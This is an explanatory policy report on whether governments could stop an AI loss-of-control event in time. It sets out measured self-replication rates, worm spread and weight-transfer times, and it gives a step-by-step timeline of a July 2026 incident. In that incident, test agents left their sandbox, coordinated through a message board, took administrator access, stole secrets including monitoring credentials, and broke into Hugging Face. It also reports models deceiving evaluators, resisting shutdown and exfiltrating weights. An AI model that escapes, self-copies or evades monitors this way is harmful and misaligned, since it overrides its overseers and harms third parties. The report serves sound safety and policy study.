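# Whether governments could detect and stop an AI loss-of-control event in time

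## What a loss-of-control event is and what a timely response requires

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the concern early in the history of computing, and lawmakers have recently taken it up. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. In the European Union, the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists it as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. These reports and assessments help only if somebody can act on them soon enough. Software acts in seconds, while companies, agencies and courts tend to need hours, days or weeks. For a timely response, governments would have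 to learn of a loss-of-control event and stop it while that is still possible.

Experts disagree about whether a severe loss-of-control event could happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a consensus review of the science, reports that some consider the severe scenarios implausible while others take even human extinction seriously. The experimental evidence does little to resolve this disagreement. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that such an event would probably require, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating reflects the quality of the experiments, many of which took place in artificial settings, not the probability of loss of control. It also covers only systems available up to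 mid-2025, which leaves out more than a year of rapid progress.

### Whether control can come back

Definitions of loss of control differ most on whether control must be hard or impossible to regain. The EU's Code of Practice refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves open whether they regain it. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and would include a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The Safety Report's much narrower definition requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is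 that much of this literature never explains what being in control consists of.

Under the narrow reading, a runaway system that its developer stopped after three hours with modest losses would not count as a loss of control. People studying emergency response could then study only events in which the response failed or succeeded after enormous losses. The broader reading, which the definition at the start of this section follows, includes the successful responses, but it also includes trivial failures, such as a model that cheats on a test.

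A loss-of-control event is a specific episode whose beginning people could in principle date. This excludes what researchers call passive loss of control, in which a society gradually hands over so many decisions to AI systems that human oversight withers. Even an active event may have no clear start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses Hemingway's line about bankruptcy, "Gradually, and then suddenly", to describe how an operator might lose control of a system. People may therefore recognise the first unintended action only in hindsight, when some of the time available to respond has already passed.

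### Misuse and ordinary malfunction

In a loss-of-control event, an AI system acts without anyone directing it. Misuse differs in that a person directs the system to do harm and it complies, so police can look for that person and the developer can close the account. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was referring to loss of control when he warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library.

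One model can pose both misuse and loss-of-control risks. When the AI company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of its skill at exploiting software flaws, most commentary treated the model as a misuse risk. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to treat it as a loss-of-control risk instead. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, for example if someone instructs a system to escape oversight and it then stops taking instructions from anyone. To the victim, an intrusion by a criminal's tool and one by a runaway system could look identical for some time.

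The boundary between loss of control and ordinary malfunction is less clear. The Safety Report lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, alongside false information and flawed code, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A malfunction becomes loss of control when people can no longer reliably correct the system or shut it down. Two incidents from 2025 fall near the boundary. A coding system wiped a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, a system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest. Both systems acted against their instructions, but people could still stop them easily.

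### Agents, weights and copies

Most of the scenarios involve an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction. An agent may be able to run programs, send messages or open accounts, so a mistake can have effects outside the conversation before anyone has read its output.

An agent runs on a trained model, which consists of a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, so switching off one machine does not affect a copy on another.

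Self-copying is when an AI system installs a working copy of itself on other computers. The Safety Report describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied code and weights, which researchers had presented as its own, to new servers. It also reported in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks. Uuk and colleagues found only two usable studies of replication, and their results conflicted. Both assessments are based on models that are less capable than newer ones, so they offer little reassurance now.

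Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including in training and tests, whether or not the company releases it. An event could begin during internal deployment, with a model that no official has heard of. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers detection far easier in a development environment than in the wild, but government benefits only if the developer shares what it finds.

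### How severe, and how hard to stop

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to organise the competing definitions of loss of control. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published their report as *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already set in motion. From this they derived three degrees of loss of control.

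| Degree | What it covers | Boundary | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience; containment is relatively easy | Below about $1.4 billion in losses | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containment is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two degrees | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

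The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. They regard Deviation as falling short of loss of control proper because Apollo Research wants different legal duties and operational responses for each degree. The aim is that officials neither overreact to a deleted database nor under-prepare for a crisis.

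The vocabulary is useful, but the measurement behind it is weaker than the two axes suggest. Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to estimate separately, so they used the same economic estimate for both axes. Their graph therefore has no independent measure of how hard an event is to stop, which is the property that matters most to a responder. A model copy sitting idle on rented servers in an unknown country, for example, has caused no losses, which suggests Deviation, but it is not easy to contain, which rules Deviation out. The degrees also describe finished events. Officials in the second hour of an incident cannot know which degree they are facing, and Stix and colleagues accept that an event can cascade from one degree to the next.

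Starting from the Safety Report's definition, Gruetzemacher separates loss-of-control events in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. The first kind calls for a response plan, because a response can succeed. No plan helps after an event of the second kind, so the work has to be done beforehand, for example by ensuring that people can physically shut down large power stations whatever happens to the software. He divides the first kind into adversarial events, in which a system works against human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control because of the interaction or speed of many systems. Containment can range from isolating a single data centre to cutting off electricity and production on a scale that might affect billions of people.

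The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the system is impossible or extremely costly. By this definition, it comes at the start of Gruetzemacher's costly range. A government that regained control by shutting down national networks would therefore still have acted too late.

Gruetzemacher also describes a "self-exfiltration window" before that moment, when a highly capable system has just begun to operate independently but has not yet spread or built up spare infrastructure. The system still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. He calls the window narrow but does not estimate its length.

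### Six steps and a deadline

Response time starts with the first unintended action, whether or not anyone notices it. Detection ends when someone, most probably at the developer, recognises that something has gone wrong. Reporting ends when a responsible official learns of it. Attribution means establishing that an AI system caused the event, which system it was, and whether a person directed it. Officials must then decide what to do and issue a shutdown order, a legally binding instruction to restrict, suspend or switch off the system. Execution begins with the order and ends when the system and any copies have stopped.

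Other accounts divide the sequence into fewer steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, while Gruetzemacher adapts the cybersecurity routine of detection, verification, response and recovery. Neither has a separate step for the company telling the state or for the state finding a legal power to use, and both can take days.

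Response time is the total time from the first unintended action to the completed stop. Let T be the time from that same action to the point of no return. If the steps follow one another, the condition for success is:

t(detect) + t(report) + t(attribute) + t(decide) + t(order) + t(execute) < T

Burglar alarms work on the same principle. The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses it as P > D + R, meaning that a protective barrier must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. In his example of a jewellery shop, detection and the arrival of the police take 121 seconds, so window glass that resists for longer than that defeats the robbery. A shopkeeper can test the glass, but nobody can look up T for an AI system. The system can also alter both sides of the inequality, because evading oversight lengthens detection and self-copying brings the point of no return closer.

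How long detection takes can decide whether a response is in time. Suppose T is 48 hours. If detection takes 30 hours, 18 hours remain for the other five steps, and a company that took the full 24 hours allowed by a reporting deadline would overrun T. If detection takes ten minutes, the company and officials have almost two days. Detection alone can also use up all of T. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

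The steps of a real response rarely happen one at a time. Engineers can trace the cause while lawyers draft the notice to government, and, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, intervention need not wait for a full explanation. When steps run in parallel, only the longest adds to the total. Some steps may also be skipped, since a developer can spot a misbehaving agent and cut its access before any official knows. The sum of the step times is therefore an upper bound on response time, provided that each includes false starts, such as an order sent to the wrong company. Success is guaranteed if the sum is below T, and otherwise depends on how much the responders can overlap or skip.

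Evidence from conventional cybersecurity suggests that much of the delay in responding to an attack is human. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested language models on an attack whose core took 60 seconds, and even the slowest model analysed each five-minute stretch of records in under two minutes. The paper says that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of a security team's total response time, though its experiment did not measure this. If an AI system hid its activity, detection could take up more of that time. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which involved many thousands of actions. It notes that such volume can shrink the time people have to respond, but finds no common measure for comparing the speeds of attack and defence.

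### Knowing, being allowed to act, and having an effect

Discussions of government readiness often conflate three questions: whether a government would learn of an event in time, whether the law would let it act in time, and whether its action would still work. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a related distinction for the individual human overseer, who needs good enough information, time to weigh it, the power to step in, and some way to alter what happens next. They write that approval becomes largely formal without these, and the same applies to a ministry.

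Whether a government learns of a loss-of-control event in time depends on detection and reporting, which broad legal powers do not speed up. Uuk and colleagues caution that the most severe incidents after a model's release may not be "detectable, attributable, or recoverable from". Once informed, the government must still decide what to do and issue an order in time. It can stall at this stage because, as Somani and colleagues found, no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

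Whether the action would still work is a technical question, and once the point of no return has passed, neither early warning nor a sound statute can make it work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a small version of the problem, in which operators plan to take down a coding agent as soon as they confirm that it is scheming against them. By then its code may already be in a product, and the take-down cannot undo harm that has happened. The paper proposes holding back everything the agent writes until it has passed review, so that preventing harm does not depend on how fast the operators act. If any code slips through, the operators must trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, remove it from every build and check it again, because a shutdown order that named only the agent would leave that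 code in place.

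## How fast an event could unfold

No one knows how long governments would have to respond, but researchers have measured some of the processes that determine it. The pace of an event depends on how quickly agents act, how many run at once, whether they can copy themselves, and what each copy needs to run. In laboratory tests, a small model can now break into a poorly defended server and install a copy of itself there in under an hour. How far such copies could spread depends mostly on how much suitable hardware they can find.

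### Agents, numbers and hardware

Even a moderately fast agent can outpace the people watching it. If a hundred agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 36,000 actions in an hour, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 300 hours to read them. These figures are invented, but the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved many thousands of actions. At that volume, people can read only samples and have to leave the rest to automatic monitors.

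Agents also work for longer without supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of tasks that models can reliably complete alone, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months. Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of 12 hours. A model may finish much sooner than a person would, but an operator who hands over a whole day's work has less reason to check on it, so an unintended action early in the job could go unnoticed until the end.

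A developer can run thousands of agents on its own computers, so an event during internal deployment could be large without any self-copying, but the developer can turn those computers off. Self-copying matters because it moves the system onto machines that the developer does not control and may not know about.

Each copy needs the weights, a computer with enough memory, and either money to pay for computing or stolen access to it. These needs vary enormously between models. Some of the largest may have more than five trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte per parameter, such a model would need at least 63 Nvidia H100s, common data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it could hardly run outside a data centre. Some open-weight models, which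 anyone may download, are small enough to run on a single chip that rents for a dollar or two an hour.

### Measured self-copying

Researchers first tested the separate skills a model would need to replicate itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, extracting weights, installing a model on new computers and keeping it running. In 2025 the five models tested could rent cloud computers and write self-propagating programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that lasted. AISI cautioned that a model could pass every task and still fail to combine the skills. Raizada and Chavarria (2025) built *SOCK*, a benchmark for copies that persist across different computers, and also found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty retaining context.

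By May 2026, models could break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of themselves there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to do this and counted a run as successful when the new copy answered queries. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model that fits on one data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), not counting another 11 in which it refused the task. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, not counting another 77 refusals.

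Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in that study, 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights because it could not access its own. The 81% therefore measures how well a leading model can break into an easy target and set up another model. It is weak evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could have stolen its own weights from Anthropic, which would be the harder part of an escape.

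Each time an AI model copied itself to another machine, it took 30 to 60 minutes. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy launching the next attack. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. Such chains are not yet reliable. When Air and colleagues tested successive steps separately, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

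On a larger network, copies of a program can compensate for each other's failures. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) that uses an open-weight model to plan each attack. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. But other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed, and after a week the worm was running on 20.4 machines on average.

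The number of copies in that experiment grew by a roughly constant amount at first, rather than doubling repeatedly, and then more slowly as the easy targets ran out. Even this pace may overstate how fast a real worm would spread, because all the copies drew on a shared pool of chips. A real worm that started with one suitable machine might have had to wait for computing power. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm managed to set up its model on a captured machine with its own chip in 69% of 32 attempts.

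In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with nine billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also tested a worm on a simulated network of eight cheap devices. Using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Here too the agent was installing a weaker model, with eight billion parameters, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

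All three experiments made the agent's task easier than it would be in practice. Air and colleagues gave their agents the target's address, and each target had one simple flaw and no defences. Every machine in the Guan experiment had at least one known weakness and no antivirus software. In a post that Nolan quotes, Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed," since the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords.

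Kurtzer's objection is a good reason not to apply these success rates to the wider internet. It matters less for the time each copy takes, because once an agent is inside a server, transferring a large file and starting a model take about as long on a well-defended server as on a weak one. The models in these tests are no longer the strongest available, so today's agents would probably succeed more often under the same conditions.

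The tests also measured what models can do when told to. The evidence on whether they would copy themselves unprompted is more reassuring. Air and colleagues, citing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, note that the success rate on the institute's self-copying tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that it saw no spontaneous attempts. They also describe an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then extracted its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Models may therefore need a particular trigger, but officials would have no way of knowing in advance which triggers exist.

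### Moving the weights

The size of a model's weights file limits how quickly the model can move. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, 2 hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, a more typical speed for a home or small office. These are minimum times, since other traffic usually shares the connection.

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so the transfer would account for a quarter to a half of that time, and breaking in, installing software and starting the model would account for the rest. A faster connection could therefore save at most 16 minutes per copy.

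Transferring the largest models' weights might take long enough for a developer to react. A five-terabyte file needs more than an hour at 10 gigabits per second and about 11 hours at 1 gigabit per second. A company that watches its outgoing traffic could cut the connection before the transfer finished, and an incomplete weights file is of little use. But if the weights are already public, there may be no unusual transfer for the developer to notice. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this.

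### Doubling and its ceiling

If each copy can make further copies, each extra day of delay adds more copies than the day before. When the number of copies doubles every d days, a delay of t days multiplies it by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of one day, a three-day delay multiplies the number of copies by 8 and a nine-day delay by 512. This doubling time is hypothetical, since nobody has measured one for AI systems on the open internet, and the result is extremely sensitive to it.

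| Doubling time | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | ×4 | ×64 | ×262,144 |
| 1 day | ×2 | ×8 | ×512 |
| 3 days | ×1.3 | ×2 | ×8 |

Doubling times based on laboratory results assume that every copy always has another suitable machine within reach. On that assumption, if a copy takes an hour to make and every attempt succeeds, the number of copies doubles every hour and passes 16 million within a day. If only a third of attempts succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B, the number doubles about every two and a half hours and still reaches close to a thousand after a day. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle, because few servers on the internet have the necessary chips and fewer still are open to attack.

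A standard formula for growth under a limit shows what this scarcity does. Let K be the number of machines that the system could find, enter and use. Starting from one copy, the number after t days is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Suppose there is only enough hardware for 200 copies (K = 200), and the number of copies starts at one with an initial doubling time of one day. After three days there are about 7.7 copies, compared with 8 if hardware were unlimited. After nine days there are about 144, compared with 512. Scarce hardware limits how large an event can become, but it gives responders hardly any extra time at the start, when there are still few enough copies to track down.

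A system could also rent machines. At the prices Air and colleagues give, running a thousand copies of Qwen3.6-27B would cost between $24,000 and $48,000 a day. The system would have to earn or steal that money and get past the cloud companies' identity checks, and each payment would leave a record.

Cheap household devices would raise the limit on how many machines an AI worm could use, but would add little computing power. Zhou and Freeman's team ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to 华尔街见闻. A token is a word or part of one, so a thousand of them would take about 43 minutes. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had more than two million machines at its peak. A worm that captured that many could run about 133,000 copies at once, but their combined output would equal only that of about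 40 H100s, according to the article. Even that estimate looks too high, because it assumes 80,000 tokens per second, and at the measured speed the copies would produce about 52,000.

Such a worm would also spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect it to take days to double in size. If it doubled every three days, it would take about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million. They worry about it mainly because it would have no central point where it could be shut off.

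### A fast worm for comparison

The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how quickly a self-copying program can spread when almost nothing holds it back. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues measured the outbreak and found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before any government could have issued an order. It infected at least 75,000 machines in all. At the initial rate it would have reached that total in under two and a half minutes, but its own traffic overloaded the networks and slowed its spread.

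Slammer is nevertheless a poor guide to how fast a large AI system could spread. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 300 million times larger. Slammer also ran on any computer with the vulnerable database software, whereas a large model needs a lot of memory, and special chips to run at a useful speed. An AI system would therefore take minutes or hours to copy its weights to another machine, while Slammer could copy itself in a fraction of a second.

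In other respects, Slammer was easier to stop. It exploited one flaw, for which Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and network operators could block it by filtering one kind of traffic. It also generated so much traffic that they noticed it almost at once. The worm that Guan and colleagues built can try something else when an attack fails, so fixing one flaw would not stop it. It also used published warnings to exploit flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

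An AI system could also cause harm quickly without moving its weights. The models tested in *RepliBench* could already write self-propagating programs in 2025, so an agent could release a small conventional worm while its weights stayed in place. Similarly, copies of the Guan worm on weak machines sent their questions to a model running on a stronger one. Estimates based on weight transfer describe how fast the model itself could spread, but the damage could spread much faster.

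### Sudden or gradual onset

These calculations all start from the moment the system begins to act on its own. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology question that starting point. One of them, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says that loss of control "happens incrementally". A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and only later act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. She thinks the most dangerous scenario is one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late, and she prefers systematic monitoring to "a rushed intervention" during a crisis.

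Her argument has some support so far. Researchers have seen models deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in tests, but nobody has documented a model escaping its developer and copying itself across the internet. If small failures usually come before large ones, a government that collected and studied the small ones could act weeks or months before a large one, and how fast a model can copy itself would matter much less. It would be a mistake for governments to spend everything on emergency response and miss these early failures.

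An event that begins gradually could still end quickly. On the institute's five-level severity scale, people can still reverse the situation at level three, but that ability may start to fail at level four. Ritika Verma, a co-author, describes responders at level four as "racing against" the problem. Stix and colleagues similarly expect society to drift into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control. A system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction, would then trigger the loss of control.

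On this view, the build-up could take years and consist largely of decisions people made for good commercial reasons, such as giving an agent access to more of a company's systems. The time available to respond is counted from the first unintended action. Each earlier decision can shorten that time, because the agent does not have to break into systems it can already use.

In effect, the two sides disagree about whether people will recognise the early signs. Tkeshelashvili acknowledges that people may fail to recognise a known risk when it appears, and says that companies often dismiss such behaviour in working products as "glitches". A government that relies on warnings alone therefore depends on somebody interpreting them correctly, but preparing only for a sudden event risks ignoring months of evidence. The research does not establish whether an event would be sudden or follow warnings,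 so it makes sense to prepare for both.

### Three kinds of event

How well a government can respond to an event depends on how fast it moves and whether anyone can see it. A slow, visible event is the easiest to handle because ordinary procedures have time to work. The other three combinations of speed and visibility call for different preparations.

A fast and visible event takes little time to detect and report because its effects, such as failing networks, are obvious. Most of the delay comes from deciding what to do and finding someone with the authority to do it. Governments need officials on duty at all hours who can reach the right engineers, and they need to decide in advance what those officials may do on incomplete information. Even this may be too slow for the fastest events. Gruetzemacher notes that some could move faster than people can make decisions, which would leave only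 automatic safeguards.

In a fast and hidden event, the model finishes copying itself before anyone looks. A stolen model might take an hour to install itself on a new server, and the signs can resemble normal business because, as Air and colleagues point out, companies routinely move large models and run them on the same kinds of chips. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every day, it would grow 1,024-fold in that time, unless the hardware ran out first. Faster government orders would do little about that, so governments would gain most from earlier detection by developers and by the companies that rent out computing power. Officials who learn of such an event should assume that copies exist elsewhere and that stopping it will take much more than switching off one system.

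On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That was fast, but AISI owned the machines and had a security team watching their traffic. The hour also excludes the agents' activity before anyone noticed, which the institute describes as "sustained".

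A slow, hidden event could be a worm that doubles every few days on neglected household devices, or a model inside a company that misleads its overseers a little more each month. Officials would have time to deliberate but no obvious reason to do so, because each sign looks trivial on its own and the people who see the signs may work for different companies. Emergency powers are of little use until someone connects the signs. That requires routine reporting of minor incidents, analysts who compare the reports over months, and an agreed threshold at which a pattern justifies action even though no single incident does. With a low threshold, government will investigate many false alarms, but a high one may delay action until the event is already unfolding quickly.

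## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion, step by step

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, nine days after the agents got in, OpenAI realised that they were its own. The timing of the response is unusually well documented, because both companies published timelines and OpenAI gave times for most of the main events in a technical report of 26 August.

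The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the safeguards that protect its products, in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model drove most of the intrusion. The event therefore began in internal deployment, with a model that only a few OpenAI staff used.

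### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came two months before the break-in, during training. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it could not access tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software. On 12 May, another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the server became an improvised message board. Agents first reached the internet through the server at 18:24 on 26 May (all times are in UTC).

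Around the same date, an internal team saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Also on 26 May, agents in a separate research project found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them without permission to create a repository on the site. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July. OpenAI has found no evidence that the earlier episode led to the intrusion.

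A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the server on 26 June, and they kept using it until the server failed under the load late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders opened a security incident, discovered the administrator access and took the server offline. They had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

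According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The team that had seen the board in May and the 27 June responders did know about it. OpenAI had therefore detected a problem three times before its agents entered Hugging Face. Only the 5 July discovery interrupted the evaluations, for about two days. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

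### The campaign of 8 to 13 July

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which took place between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents averaged about one action every 22 seconds over those 107.8 hours, but the pace varied. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, or about one every 11 seconds.

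These rates are lower than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. If a person needed 30 seconds to read each action, two people reading continuously could have kept up with the average rate, and three with the busiest day. The true rate was probably higher, because the 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover. Knowing which agents to watch would have been harder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two organisations that study AI risks, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a new message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or over 550 an hour.

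The agents obtained the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first command on one at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters. A defender who noticed the first command the next morning would have been too late to keep them out of the wider system. The agents eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the models carried out in hours an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks.

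### Detection and containment at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real threats from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company then closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July.

It is less clear when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, places detection "earlier this week", so on Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Since the attack ended on 13 July, that would put detection on or about 11 July, the day the agents got in. Detection therefore took between a few hours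 and about two days. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. METR's investigators found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that activity wound down afterwards. An intrusion that was already losing most of its agents would have been easier to contain.

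By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model was involved. It wrote of an "attacker" who might have been using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open one. When the company tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and did in hours what it said would usually take days.

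### How OpenAI made the connection

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack, but the company apparently did not suspect them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

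OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 on 19 July. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, and responders saw no link to Hugging Face at the time. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, took control of an underlying machine, and created a new administrator account. One agent finished its assigned test task three minutes before the shutdown began.

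On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's server and of an outside account the agents had used for storage. The two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

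Accounts differ over what led OpenAI to recognise this. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. According to CTech's version of a Reuters story, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. By then, it reports, at least a week had passed since the first troubling behaviour. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, adds from the same reporting that staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI said that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

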